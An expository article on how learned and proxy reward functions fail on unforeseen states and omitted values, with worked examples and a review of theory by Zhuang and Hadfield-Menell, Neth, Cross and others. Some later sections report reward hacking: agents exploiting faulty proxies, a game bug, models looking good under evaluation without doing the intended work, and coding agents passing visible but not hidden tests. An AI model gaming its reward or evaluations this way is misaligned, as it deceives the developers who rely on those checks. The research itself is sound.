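# How learned reward functions handle unforeseen situations and values nobody specified

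## Learned rewards and what they leave out

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system adjusts its behaviour to collect more of a numerical score, called the reward. Board games and video games supply such a score, but most tasks that people would like to hand over to machines do not. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the examples of cleaning a table and scrambling an egg, where there is no obvious formula for turning a robot's sensor readings into a score. Engineers therefore often have the system learn its reward from people's choices, their behaviour, or a rough formula that a designer wrote as a first attempt. Most modern language models are developed with supervision from reward models, which are neural networks trained on human judgements to score behaviour or text, according to *Compression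 Precedes, Content Decides* (2026).

A reward learned in this way is based only on a limited number of situations and the things people thought to show or mention. Eventually the system meets a situation nobody considered, or affects something nobody told it to value.

### States, actions and rewards

A robot delivers parcels across a campus divided into a grid of cells. The *state* is the robot's situation at a given moment, here the cell it occupies and what lies in the cells around it. An *action* is a move to a neighbouring cell. A *policy* is a rule for choosing an action in each state, and a *trajectory* is the sequence of states and actions that results. The *reward function* assigns a number to each state, or to each action taken in a state, and the score of a trip is the sum of these numbers. The best policy has the highest expected score. The states, actions and reward function,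 together with the probabilities that an action leads from one state to another, make up a Markov decision process.

Grids of this kind are a standard test environment. Leike, Martic and colleagues built a set of them for *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), none larger than ten cells by ten, in which a simulated agent loses 1 point at every step and gains 50 for reaching the goal. The loss per step makes shorter trips score higher.

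In the same grids, the agent receives a visible reward, while a hidden performance function scores what the designers wanted from it. Ordinary reinforcement learning treats the two as one. The visible reward corresponds to a *proxy reward*, the written or learned function that the system optimises. The performance function corresponds to the *true reward*, which would score outcomes as the people concerned would want them scored. Researchers can write both functions for a test grid. Outside the laboratory, Leike and colleagues point out, the true reward exists only implicitly, in the behaviour the designer hopes for, and neither the designer nor the machine has access to it.

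Designers use proxies for practical reasons. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, describe a recommender system meant to improve its users' well-being. Well-being is hard to measure, so engineers count clicks or minutes watched instead. The true reward is itself an idealisation, since it rests on the assumption that one function can represent everyone concerned. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, notes that a reward model may predict most held-out human choices correctly and still fail systematically for a minority of the people who made them.

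### Three ways to learn a reward

*Preference learning* fits a reward to people's choices between pairs of behaviours or answers. Christiano and colleagues showed contractors two video clips of a simulated robot or a game, each one to two seconds long, and asked which was better. The reward model then had to predict the answers. The link between reward and choice is the Bradley-Terry model, which *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes as the canonical basis for reward models:

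$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{e^{r(A)}}{e^{r(A)} + e^{r(B)}}$$

Here *r(A)* is the total reward the model assigns to clip *A*. Training adjusts the model until these probabilities match the recorded choices as closely as possible. If a three-step delivery scores −3 and a seven-step delivery scores −7, the formula predicts that a person will prefer the shorter one about 98% of the time. Christiano and colleagues also allowed a 10% chance that the person answers at random, because people still make mistakes when the difference between the clips is large. This lowers the prediction to about 93%. The formula uses only the difference in reward, so adding 100 points to both clips changes nothing. The choices therefore determine how much better one behaviour is than another, but not the overall level of reward.

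*Inverse reinforcement learning* starts from observed behaviour and asks what reward would explain it. People do not act perfectly, so the method needs a model of how behaviour follows from reward that leaves room for mistakes. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, supplied one that is still in wide use:

$$P(\text{path}) = \frac{e^{r(\text{path})}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_{\text{all available paths}} e^{r(\text{path})}$$

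The model assigns equal probability to paths with equal reward, and each extra point of reward multiplies a path's probability by about 2.7. Even a poor path has a nonzero probability. Ziebart and colleagues fitted the model to more than 100,000 miles of driving by 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, describing each route by 22 features such as road type, speed and turns. On trips held back from training, the predicted route shared 78.8% of its distance with the one the driver took, compared with 72.4% for a prediction based only on travel time.

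The method can predict routes well without having found the drivers' reward, because many rewards fit the same behaviour. In the extreme case, the reward is zero everywhere and any behaviour is optimal. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018) traces this case back to the earliest work on the subject. The exponential formula rules it out, because a driver with no preferences would wander at random and the taxi drivers plainly did not, but the general problem remains. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Gleave and Toyer, 2022) separates harmless ambiguities, such as doubling every reward, from those that change which policy is best. The harmful ones may show up only in states that the demonstrations never reached.

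Methods with *reward uncertainty* respond by keeping many candidate rewards, each with a probability, where the standard versions of preference learning and inverse reinforcement learning keep only the best-fitting one. Bayes' rule does the bookkeeping:

$$P(r \mid \text{choice}) \propto P(\text{choice} \mid r)\, P(r)$$

Each observed choice raises the probability of the candidate rewards that made it likely and lowers the probability of the others. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, showed that comparisons, demonstrations and even a designer's written reward can all be modelled as a person choosing from a set of options and picking better ones more often. A parameter β, which multiplies the reward in the exponent, sets how reliably the person picks the better options. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) builds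 on this model. In an example from Jeon and colleagues, a person compares two paths to the same goal and chooses the one that avoids a rug. If the person chose without error, this eliminates every candidate reward that favours walking on the rug, but it gives no information about the value of the goal, since both paths end there.

Reward uncertainty is therefore more a way of representing the available information than a rival source of it. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) applies this approach to written rewards, treating the designer's formula as evidence about good behaviour only in the environment the designer wrote it for. Keeping many candidate rewards takes more computation. Gleave and Toyer reported in 2022 that Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning had worked only in relatively simple settings, while methods that estimate a single reward had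 scaled to simulated robots with continuous controls.

### Two gaps in a learned reward

An *unanticipated state* is a situation that the designers did not consider and that the training data does not cover. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues imagine an engineer who builds a robot to navigate lawns and dirt paths. She trains a classifier to recognise the two kinds of ground and assigns a reward to each. In use, the robot encounters lava, which was absent from the training data. The classifier has no correct label for lava, so it outputs a meaningless one, which produces what Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call "an arbitrary reward evaluation". Nothing marks this reward as arbitrary, so the planner treats it the same way as the well-founded rewards for grass and dirt.

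Milder cases are common in robotics. *GIFT* (Amin, Dennler and Bobu, 2026) gives the example of a robot that has learned to pack a paintbrush for an art class. Its learned reward may score paintbrushes correctly but assign an arbitrary value to modelling clay, which belongs in the same bag.

For language models, unfamiliar situations are unfamiliar kinds of text, and training itself can produce them. It rewards any answer that scores highly, so it can push the model towards styles, lengths and formats that were rare in the comparisons people judged. *From Approximation to Emergence* defines the *reward-model generalisation gap* as the difference between how well the reward model predicts preferences on its training data and how well it predicts them on the answers of the newly optimised policy. A reward model's accuracy on the training distribution is weak evidence of its accuracy on the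 answers that optimisation produces.

An *unspecified value* is something people care about that the proxy reward leaves out or weights arbitrarily. It may cause problems even in a familiar state. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) gives the standard example, in which a robot is rewarded for moving a box across a room and a vase of water stands in its path. Even if the vase was there in every training run, a robot whose reward depends only on the box will probably knock it over, because going around takes longer.

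Amodei and colleagues used this case to define negative side effects. The designer writes an objective that focuses on one task and leaves out the rest of the surroundings. Such an objective "implicitly expresses indifference" towards everything it omits, including things it may be harmful to change. The system will trade away a feature with no weight in the reward for any gain on the task, however small. Adding a penalty for broken vases fixes one omission, but doesn't stop the system from damaging walls or short-circuiting sockets. Amodei and colleagues also expect side effects to be harmful on average, because the present arrangement of the world may already reflect what people prefer, so disturbing it tends to make things worse.

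Leike and colleagues built a grid environment based on this idea. The agent's shortest route to the goal pushes a box into a corner, where it gets stuck, while a longer route leaves the box where it can be moved back. The visible reward depends on the number of steps the agent takes and whether it reaches the goal. A hidden performance function also deducts 10 points for a box in a corner and 5 for a box against a wall, but the agent can't learn about these penalties from its reward.

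The two gaps call for different remedies. An alarm for unfamiliar inputs might stop the navigation robot at the edge of the new ground, but it would not go off for the vase, an ordinary object in an ordinary room. More training runs in the same room would not help either unless someone's choice depended on the state of the vase. Amodei and colleagues make a similar distinction between wrong objectives, which do harm "even in the limit of perfect learning and infinite data", and harm from training data that is too thin or poorly chosen.

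In practice the distinction can be hard to draw. In an example from Amin and colleagues, a person shows a robot how to keep a coffee cup away from a laptop. The robot may learn to avoid laptops, when the person meant that liquids should stay away from electronics. Both rewards fit the demonstrations. The learned reward is already wrong while every object is familiar, but the mistake becomes visible only when the robot carries a glass of water past some other device. A side effect can also come from an omission in unfamiliar surroundings. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues classify the drive onto lava as a negative side effect too, because the designer's reward left lava out.

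### Wrong weights, wrong concept, too narrow a scope

Pan and colleagues classify more finely how a proxy reward differs from the true one, using road traffic as an example. Suppose a city wants short commutes and wants drivers to avoid hard acceleration, which wastes fuel.

- **Wrong weights** (their term is *misweighting*). The proxy counts both commuting time and acceleration but gives acceleration too little weight, so cars emit too much carbon.
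- **Wrong concept** (*ontological* misspecification). The proxy measures congestion by average speed, where the true reward uses average commuting time.
- **Too narrow a scope.** Monitoring every road costs too much, so the city measures speed on highways only, and congestion moves to the side streets.

A reward for average speed can look harmless for a long time, even if the real goal is shorter commutes, because the two usually improve together. In a simulation of cars joining a highway, smaller learned policies slowed traffic slightly so that a car could merge. Larger policies stopped the joining car on the ramp, which kept the average speed higher but left the car's passengers stuck there.

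Pan and colleagues built nine faulty proxies in simulations of traffic, epidemic policy, insulin dosing and a video game. Optimising the proxy lowered the true reward in one of the four cases with wrong weights, three of the four with a wrong concept, and the only case with too narrow a scope. Nine hand-made cases are too few to rank the errors by danger, and the categories are open to judgement. Pan and colleagues class an epidemic proxy that ignores political cost as a wrong concept, for example, but it could also be seen as wrong weights, with one weight at zero. The categories are still useful as a checklist, because each kind of error suggests a different question to ask the designer.

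### A choice between two routes

Adding numbers to the delivery robot example makes the problem of the unanticipated state exact. The robot has two routes to its destination. The short route takes 3 steps and crosses one cell of a kind that never appeared in training. The long route takes 7 steps, all over known cells. The robot loses 1 point per step. The unfamiliar cell is worth 0 points if it is harmless paving, or −20 if it is something like wet concrete.

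| Route | Steps | Score if the cell is worth 0 | Score if the cell is worth −20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 3 | −3 | −23 |
| Long | 7 | −7 | −7 |

The short route is thus 4 points better or 16 points worse. To see why training cannot settle which, write the reward of a path as

$$r_w(\text{path}) = -(\text{number of steps}) + w \times (\text{number of unfamiliar cells crossed})$$

with *w* equal to 0 or −20. On every path in the training data the number of unfamiliar cells is zero, so *w* drops out and both candidate rewards give the path the same score. The Bradley-Terry formula then yields the same probability for every recorded comparison, whichever candidate is true. So does the formula for observed behaviour: the training maps contain no unfamiliar cell, so the sum *Z* over available paths is the same as well. Each observation multiplies the odds between the two candidates by exactly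 1. A robot that begins with even odds still has even odds after a million deliveries.

This holds only if the cell is missing from the training *maps*, and not just from the paths people took, because avoiding a cell is informative only when people could have entered it. If a training map had included such a cell and offered the same two routes, the formula would give the detour a probability of about 2% under *w* = 0 and almost 100% under *w* = −20. One person taking the detour would therefore shift the odds by roughly 55 to 1 in favour of −20.

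A reward written by a designer does no better. Suppose the designer wrote "minus 1 per step" for maps without the strange cell. On those maps, either candidate reward would have produced the same behaviour. A robot that takes the formula literally assigns no penalty to the cell itself and crosses it. Under Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' approach, the robot would instead treat the two candidates as equally likely, since the designer had no occasion to distinguish between them.

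A system that keeps a single estimate must still assign the cell a value, and any value above −4 makes it choose the short route. A linear model trained with a penalty on large weights gives zero weight to a feature it has never encountered. A neural network produces whatever value its training on other cells implies. In both cases the choice of route is an accident of the fitting method. To do better, the system needs information from outside the training data, such as a prior belief about unfamiliar ground, an answer from a person, or a judgement about which known cell the new one resembles. Amin and colleagues get the judgement about resemblance from a language model, which infers the purpose behind the demonstrations and uses it to match clay with paintbrushes, so the match is only as good as the model's guess about that purpose.

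## What an omitted value costs

A system can change things that its reward leaves out. In *Of myths and moonshine* (2014), the computer scientist Stuart Russell wrote that a system optimising many variables, when its objective depends on only some of them, "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values". If people care about one of those variables, the result may be very bad for them.

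A designer most needs to know how much harm a particular omission will cause, and the words "often" and "may" leave that open. Several later papers replace them with exact conditions.

### Attributes on a shared budget

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2020) describes the state of the world with *L* numbers, called attributes. Each attribute measures something people care about, and the true reward rises whenever any of them rises. The proxy reward depends on only *J* of the attributes, where *J* is smaller than *L*.

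A constraint function, which also rises with every attribute, cannot exceed a fixed limit. Once the world is at the limit, it can gain more of one attribute only by giving up some of another. Each attribute also has a lower bound. An optimiser moves the world gradually through the states within this limit towards the highest possible proxy reward. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume nothing about the path it takes.

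They prove in Theorem 1 that if the optimiser settles on a final state, every attribute the proxy omits is at its lower bound there. If an omitted attribute were still above its lower bound, the optimiser could reduce it slightly, which would free some of the budget without changing the proxy reward. It could then use the freed budget to increase an attribute that the proxy does count. This would raise the proxy reward, so the optimiser would not have settled on that state.

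This does not yet prove harm, because the lower bound may be tolerable or gains elsewhere may make up for the loss. Theorem 2 gives the condition under which the gains cannot make up for it. For every level of true reward *u*, the set of feasible states worth at least *u* must be *compact*, which here means that it includes its own boundary and does not stretch to infinity in any direction. Loosely, any large enough change to the world makes it either infeasible or worse than *u*.

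Suppose the set of feasible states whose true reward is at least *u* is compact for every *u*, and an omitted attribute can fall far enough. Then optimising any incomplete proxy eventually brings the true reward down to *u* or below, however low *u* is. If the set is not compact for some *u*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell can construct an incomplete proxy, and a path for the optimiser, on which the true reward keeps returning to at least some fixed level.

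Diminishing returns are the typical reason for compactness. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define the *sensitivity* of an attribute as the true reward gained per unit of budget spent on it:

$$\text{sensitivity of } s_i = \frac{\partial U / \partial s_i}{\partial C / \partial s_i}$$

Here *U* is the true reward and *C* is the constraint function. If every attribute's sensitivity shrinks towards zero as the attribute grows, and two technical conditions hold, the sets are compact. Trades that were worthwhile at first then become harmful, and the optimiser keeps making them.

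### A recommender system in numbers

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the model with a system that ranks content for users. Its designers care about advertising revenue (*a*), the quality of engagement (*b*), the diversity of the content (*c*) and the well-being of the community (*d*). The true reward is the sum of the four. Users have limited attention and the screen has limited space, so the squares of the four attributes can total at most 100. Revenue is easy to measure and well-being is extremely hard to measure, and the designers use *a* + *b* as the proxy.

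For example, suppose every lower bound is 0 and the feed starts at (2, 2, 6, 6), with plenty of diversity and well-being but little revenue. The squares add up to 80, so part of the budget is unused. The table shows one possible path, on which *a* and *b* rise together and, once the budget runs out, *c* and *d* fall together.

| Stage | *a* and *b*, each | *c* and *d*, each | Proxy reward | True reward |
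|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2 | 6 | 4 | 16 |
| Budget used up, *c* and *d* untouched | 3.74 | 6 | 7.5 | 19.5 |
| Best state for people | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| True reward back at its starting level | 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| Best state for the proxy | 7.07 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

If the system must leave *c* and *d* unchanged, the true reward stops rising at 19.5. If it may lower them, the true reward rises to its maximum of 20 and then drops to 14.1, which is worse than doing nothing.

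Much of the loss in true reward comes at the end of optimization. When all four attributes equal 5, a small gain in revenue or engagement reduces diversity or well-being by the same amount. At (7, 7, 1, 1), the reduction is seven times the gain. The last 0.14-point increase in proxy reward therefore lowers true reward by 1.9 points. A team that tracked only revenue and engagement would see both improve throughout.

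In the runs that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell plotted, every pair of proxy attributes that the designers might choose eventually led to a loss.

### How far things can fall

The philosopher Sven Neth (2026), in *Against Proxy Optimization*, accepts the model and Theorem 1 but doubts that compactness explains when proxies fail. His example has two attributes, happiness (*x*) and beauty (*y*), each with a lower bound of 0. The true reward is *x* + *y*, the proxy is *x* alone, and the budget is

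$$2^x + 2^y \le 20$$

The best feasible state has both attributes at about 3.32 and is worth 6.64. Optimising the proxy leads to a state with *y* = 0 and *x* ≈ 4.25, worth 4.25. That is worse than starting at (3, 3), which is worth 6, but slightly better than starting at (2, 2), which is worth 4.

Compactness holds in both cases, so it doesn't explain the difference between them. Theorem 2 guarantees harm only if the lower bounds are low enough, and here the lower bound on beauty stops the decline before it does much damage. If beauty could fall to −10 instead, lowering it from 0 to −10 would free just under one unit of the budget and raise happiness by about 0.07. The optimiser would still make that trade, and the final state would be worth −5.7.

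Neth also objects that compactness excludes too much. No true reward with a worst possible value can satisfy it. Every feasible state is worth at least that value, so the set in Theorem 2 becomes the set of all feasible states. This set is unbounded, because the compactness condition ignores the lower bounds and a state with less of everything is always feasible. Yet a proxy can fail even when the true reward has a worst possible value. Neth shows this by applying an S-shaped function that maps *x* + *y* into the range from 0 to 1 and preserves the order of all states. Compactness then fails, but the best state is the same and the proxy still leads away from it.

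He proposes two replacements. **Minimal Balance** requires that in every feasible state with the highest true reward, at least one omitted attribute is above its lower bound. If this holds, Theorem 1 implies that optimising the proxy cannot end in any of those states. **Actual Balance** requires that at least one omitted attribute is currently above its lower bound, and that its fall to that bound would make the world worse than it is now, whatever else improved. If this holds, optimising the proxy eventually leaves people worse off than they were at the start.

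In the example, Minimal Balance holds from both starting points because the best state contains plenty of beauty. Actual Balance holds from (3, 3), because no feasible world without beauty is worth more than 4.25, but it fails from (2, 2), where a world without beauty can be an improvement.

Actual Balance is sufficient for harm but not necessary. The recommender example does not meet this condition, because a feed with no diversity or no well-being, and 5.8 of everything else, is worth 17.3, more than the starting value of 16. The proxy still does harm because it drives down both omitted attributes at once.

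Neth's conditions also assume less about the true reward than compactness does. Actual Balance requires only a ranking of states from better to worse, and Minimal Balance requires only a set of best states. Compactness depends on the numbers the true reward assigns to states, so it is a poor fit for values that nobody can quantify.

Neth defines two measures of the loss from optimising a proxy. The *ideal proxy loss*, or regret, is the true reward of the best feasible state minus that of the state the proxy leads to. The *actual proxy loss* uses the starting state in place of the best one. In the recommender example, these are 5.9 and 1.9. Discovering and optimising the true reward would be worth the effort if that effort came to less than 5.9 on the same scale. From (2, 2) in Neth's example, the actual loss is −0.25, so optimising the proxy is better than doing nothing, but it gains only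 0.25 of a possible 2.64.

To judge an omission, a designer therefore needs to know how far the omitted thing can fall and how good the present state already is, and the reward contains neither fact. Even then, the conclusion applies only to the long run. Neth notes that none of these results shows how quickly the harm arrives, which would require assumptions about the optimiser's path.

### Proxies that leave nothing out

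A proxy can include everything people care about and still value some states wrongly. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) describes a scenario in which researchers train a system and deploy it only if its values match people's on all but a small fraction of states. The paper calls a proxy catastrophic if optimising it enough always reduces the true value to the lowest level possible in the given world.

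In the simplest case, the world has a finite number of states, *N*, each with a value between 0 and 1. People value some states more than others and give none of them a value of 1. A catastrophic proxy can then pass the test whenever it permits errors in at least 1/*N* of the states, which is one state. One such proxy gives the worst state a value of 1 and every other state its correct value, so a powerful optimiser will bring about the worst state.

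Perfect states offer some protection. If the proxy gives even one of them its correct value of 1, that state is among those the proxy rates highest, and an optimiser might choose it. A catastrophic proxy must therefore get every perfect state wrong as well as the worst one. When people's values take at least three different levels, a catastrophic proxy is possible only if the permitted fraction of errors is at least (number of perfect states + 1)/*N*.

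Cross and colleagues give the example of a system that controls two railway switches as two trains approach. Unnecessary turns cause delays, and two turns cause a crash.

| Setting | Value to people | Value in the proxy |
|---|---|---|
| Both trains go straight | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Only train 2 turns | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Only train 1 turns | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Both trains turn and crash | 0.0 | 1.0 |

The proxy is right about three of the four settings and still causes a crash. But the theorem only proves that such a proxy exists. A proxy that rated the crash at 0.5 would have the same error rate, and the system would send both trains straight on.

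The probability of the crash depends on how errors arise. Suppose training picks one setting at random and gives it a random value between 0 and 1. The system then prefers the crash only if training picks the relevant setting and gives it a value above 0.9, which happens 2.5% of the time. If no value is off by more than 0.1, the probability is zero. If training never covers collisions and the model extrapolates badly, the probability could be very high. The theorem is compatible with all three assumptions.

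Cross and colleagues acknowledge this. Calculating the probability requires a distribution over the proxies that training produces, which their model lacks. They consider a preference for simple functions. There is some evidence for this preference in machine learning, but its predictions depend on the language used to measure simplicity.

A longer list of options also makes a rare error in a learned reward more dangerous. Twenty on/off switches have more than a million settings, so ruling out a catastrophic proxy would require an error rate below one in a million. If each of a thousand bad settings independently had a one-in-a-thousand chance of outranking the best one, there would be a 63% chance that at least one did. This figure is only an illustration, because errors in a learned reward are rarely independent.

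Cross and colleagues prove that in a world with continuous states, for any test of this kind, however strict, some catastrophic proxy passes it. They construct one by adding a spike of value at the worst point, narrow enough for the test to miss. They describe this proxy as "not particularly natural".

Another result from the same paper is closer to ordinary design mistakes. A proxy can rise with every attribute people care about and still fail if it trades those attributes off at different rates than people do. For any state in which no attribute can rise without another falling, some proxy of this kind ranks that state best. A restaurant system whose reward rises with both the number of meals served and customer satisfaction may therefore serve as many meals as possible and sacrifice satisfaction entirely.

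Even a small mistake in the weights can be serious. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) analyses a proxy that gives a little reward to an intermediate goal, one useful only as a step towards the real goal. Reaching the real goal brings a large reward, followed by a very long time in an ordinary state. Staying at the intermediate goal brings a small reward at every step. Staying has the higher average reward, so the system never goes on to the real goal. In the same way, a delivery robot with a small bonus for charging could stay at its charger instead of making deliveries.

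Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, add the probabilities that existence proofs lack by treating the true reward, the proxy and the environment as random. They consider rewards that depend only on outcomes. They define performance as catastrophic when it falls below a threshold between the performance of two baseline systems. The first system acts without any information and does little good or harm, like a humanoid robot that falls over because its network is untrained. The second is highly capable and optimises an arbitrary reward, so it could rearrange the world for a purpose nobody shares.

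Under their conditions, nearly any fixed reward of this type leads to catastrophe once the system is capable enough. Avoiding this through specification alone would require an impractical amount of information about the true reward, whether from written rules or recorded choices. Limiting the system's capabilities by the right amount avoids the catastrophe and produces valuable outcomes.

The argument applies where the present state of the world is much better than what an arbitrary goal would produce. Like Actual Balance, this condition is plausible for a power grid or a city, but much less obvious for a robot that can do nothing worse than deliver a parcel late.

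### Holding things fixed or changing the proxy

No contract covers every contingency either, because drafters overlook things, some terms are hard to enforce, and thinking and drafting take time. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) compares a misspecified reward to such a contract. Outside structures such as law and shared norms help people fill the gaps, and the paper proposes research on machines that could use these structures as people do. The optimiser in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model has no such structures to draw on, so nothing stops it from sacrificing whatever the reward omits. *Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (2025) extends the comparison to language models, where a complete contract would need the right reward for every possible pair of prompt and answer.

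Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose two remedies. One is to forbid the optimiser from changing the omitted attributes. Every gain in the proxy is then a gain in the true reward, provided that the proxy values the included attributes correctly. This rule gives the 19.5 in the recommender example. Impact penalties, which reduce a system's reward when it changes the world, are meant to approximate this rule without a list of what matters.

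The other remedy is to update the proxy regularly. This alone guarantees nothing, because an optimiser might destroy a great deal of diversity for a tiny gain in revenue before anyone could react. In that worst case, the best policy is to switch the system off immediately, which gains nothing. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore add the assumption that the optimiser is *efficient*, meaning that it reduces an omitted attribute only as far as the gain in the proxy requires.

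If the optimiser is efficient, the right proxy consists of the attributes that currently have the highest sensitivity, and small improvements in this proxy always improve the true reward. In the recommender, each attribute's sensitivity is 1 divided by twice its level. At the start this is 1/4 for revenue and engagement and 1/12 for diversity and well-being, so *a* + *b* is the right proxy to begin with. It stops being right at (5, 5, 5, 5), where all four sensitivities are equal, and the original mistake was to keep using it past that point.

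The guarantee also requires that the system change the world slowly enough for people to notice and respond, and that it not obstruct the update.

Combining the two remedies can reach the best state. In each round, the designers pick the most and the least sensitive attributes as the proxy and hold all the others fixed. If each round runs to completion, the recommender goes from 16 to 18.95, 19.90, 19.95 and finally 20. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this procedure converges to an optimum under their assumptions, which include compactness and a true reward with diminishing returns.

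Neth replies that both remedies require measurements the designers didn't have, which is why they used a proxy in the first place. To hold community well-being fixed, the system has to detect changes in it. To find the attributes that most affect the true reward, someone has to know how much the reward would change with each of them.

The reply is strongest against the combined procedure, which needs the most information. Neth thinks that changing the proxy over time can sometimes help, and he describes a version that needs less information. In this version, people optimise the best proxy they have, stop when things get worse, and look for a better one. They need to know only whether the true reward is rising or falling, not its value or the sensitivity of any attribute. Regular user surveys might be enough to show this for the recommender.

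Even this can be difficult, because harm may appear long after the change that caused it, and the true reward may fall for unrelated reasons, such as a natural disaster. The plan also depends on being able to switch the system off. Cross and colleagues favour limits on how strongly a system optimises, which would reduce the damage from unnoticed errors.

### What happened when agents became stronger

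The models predict that a proxy may help at first and do harm later. Pan and colleagues looked for this pattern in 2022 by training agents on each of their nine faulty proxies and scoring them on the true reward, using neural networks of different sizes. Depending on the environment, the largest network had between a hundred and ten thousand times as many parameters as the smallest.

In four of the five cases where the true reward fell, part of the decline was an abrupt drop as the larger networks switched to a different kind of behaviour. Pan and colleagues call such a drop a *phase transition*. The blocked motorway ramp was one example.

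Another example comes from a simulated epidemic based on data from Austin, Texas. The agent could tighten or relax social distancing, and its proxy reward balanced public health against the economy but omitted political cost. Agents with larger networks imposed restrictions earlier, before many people were visibly ill. This kept both intensive-care use and the average level of restrictions low, so the proxy reward was high. But the public could see little reason for strict rules that early, so the rules carried the political cost that the proxy omitted.

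In the insulin simulation, the true reward was the expected cost of treatment to a patient with little money, while the proxy measured only medical risk. Larger networks reduced the risk of dangerously low blood sugar by giving more insulin, but at $0.32 per unit of insulin and $1,350 per emergency visit, their treatment cost more overall. The true reward declined gradually. Both this proxy and the epidemic one omit an entire attribute, as in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, and optimizing either one did harm.

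Greater capability sometimes helped. In the video game *Riverraid*, the true reward was the game score, but one proxy rewarded the agent for surviving while shooting as little as possible. Larger networks flew better, survived longer and scored more points along the way, although some agents exploited a bug that kept the plane still at the start of the level.

Pan and colleagues varied the agents' strength in other ways. A *Riverraid* proxy that gave too little weight to smooth movement did no harm as networks grew, but training on it for longer first raised the true reward and then lowered it. In the traffic simulation, finer control over acceleration reduced the true reward while the proxy reward stayed about the same. More infection testing, which gave the epidemic agent better information, tended to lower its true reward slightly.

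Proxy and true reward remained positively correlated in most cases, even for fully trained agents that were exploiting the proxy, so checking their correlation would have missed most of these failures. Extrapolating from smaller networks would have missed the abrupt drops.

Pan and colleagues therefore tried to detect bad policies by comparing their actions with those of a trusted policy that people had already checked. They tested several detectors on five of the proxies. On at least one proxy, each detector they reported ranked a bad policy above an acceptable one less than 60% of the time. Random guessing would do so 50% of the time.

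These experiments used small networks in simulations, with proxies that the researchers had designed to be faulty. They establish that stronger optimisation can make a fixed proxy suddenly worse, but not how often this happens in deployed systems. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that when large models fail, their performance on the task rarely collapses completely. More often, they learn to look good under evaluation without doing what their developers wanted.

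*SpecBench* (2026) found the opposite trend among coding agents, though in a different kind of experiment. The agents wrote software from a specification and could check it against visible tests, and the researchers then ran hidden tests. Nearly all the agents did well on the visible tests. Models that scored higher on a general knowledge test had smaller gaps between their visible and hidden results, though even the best had a gap.

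One likely reason for the difference is that the agents had different information. The agents trained by Pan and colleagues had only the faulty reward to learn from, so greater skill could only make them better at collecting it. The coding agents also had a written specification, and *SpecBench* attributes the smaller gaps to the stronger models' ability to infer what the tests were meant to check.

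## Choosing what to learn the reward from

A system can learn its reward from people's comparisons of behaviour, from demonstrations, from a reward written by a designer, or from the state in which people have left the world. Each source leaves a different part of the true reward undetermined, and more data of the same kind fills only some of these gaps.

### Evidence about a state that never came up

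The two-route example showed that comparisons, demonstrations and written rewards carry no information about the delivery robot's unfamiliar cell if the training maps lack it. Designers can safely fill this gap with comparisons, because a judge can compare clips of a simulated robot sinking into wet concrete.

The state of the environment can reveal choices that the robot never saw people make. Jeon and colleagues give the example of a robot that can reach its goal by a paved path or across a carpet. If the carpet is pristine, people must have kept off it, and the robot can infer that it should too.

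The same reasoning applies to the unfamiliar cell. Suppose every crossing leaves footprints and the cell has none. If the robot knows that one person made the trip, the smooth surface is as informative as watching the detour, and shifts the odds by about 55 to 1 towards wet concrete. If there is only a 50% chance that the person made the trip, the shift is about 2 to 1. With ten people, each with an independent 50% chance, it is more than 800 to 1. If nobody has been there since the surface was laid, the missing footprints don't change the odds.

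### Rewards that fit all the data

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2023) treats a data source as a function that turns a reward into data. If two rewards produce the same data, no amount of that data can tell them apart, and the reward is only *partially identifiable*. This ambiguity is harmless if both rewards lead to the same result in use, such as the same best policy. For several common data sources, the paper shows which changes to a reward leave the data unchanged. Two of these changes matter most here.

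**Potential shaping** gives each state *s* a number Φ(*s*), called its potential. It changes the reward for moving from *s* to *s′* by action *a* as follows:

$$R_2(s,a,s') = R_1(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

The discount rate γ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. At γ = 0.9, a point earned one step later is worth 0.9 points now. Suppose the robot is either in a yard, with a potential of 0, or at a customer's door, with a potential of 10.

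| Move | Original reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| Stay in the yard | 0 | 0 |
| Yard to door | 0 | 9 |
| Stay at the door | 1 | 0 |
| Door to yard | 0 | −10 |

The original reward gives a point for every step spent at the door, while the shaped reward gives 9 points for arriving and deducts 10 for leaving. For a robot that starts in the yard, going to the door and staying there is worth 9 points under both rewards, and walking back and forth forever is worth 0. For a robot that starts at the door, the shaped reward makes every plan worth 10 points less, so the ranking of plans is the same. People with either reward would therefore behave identically, even if they made the random mistakes that the standard models allow for.

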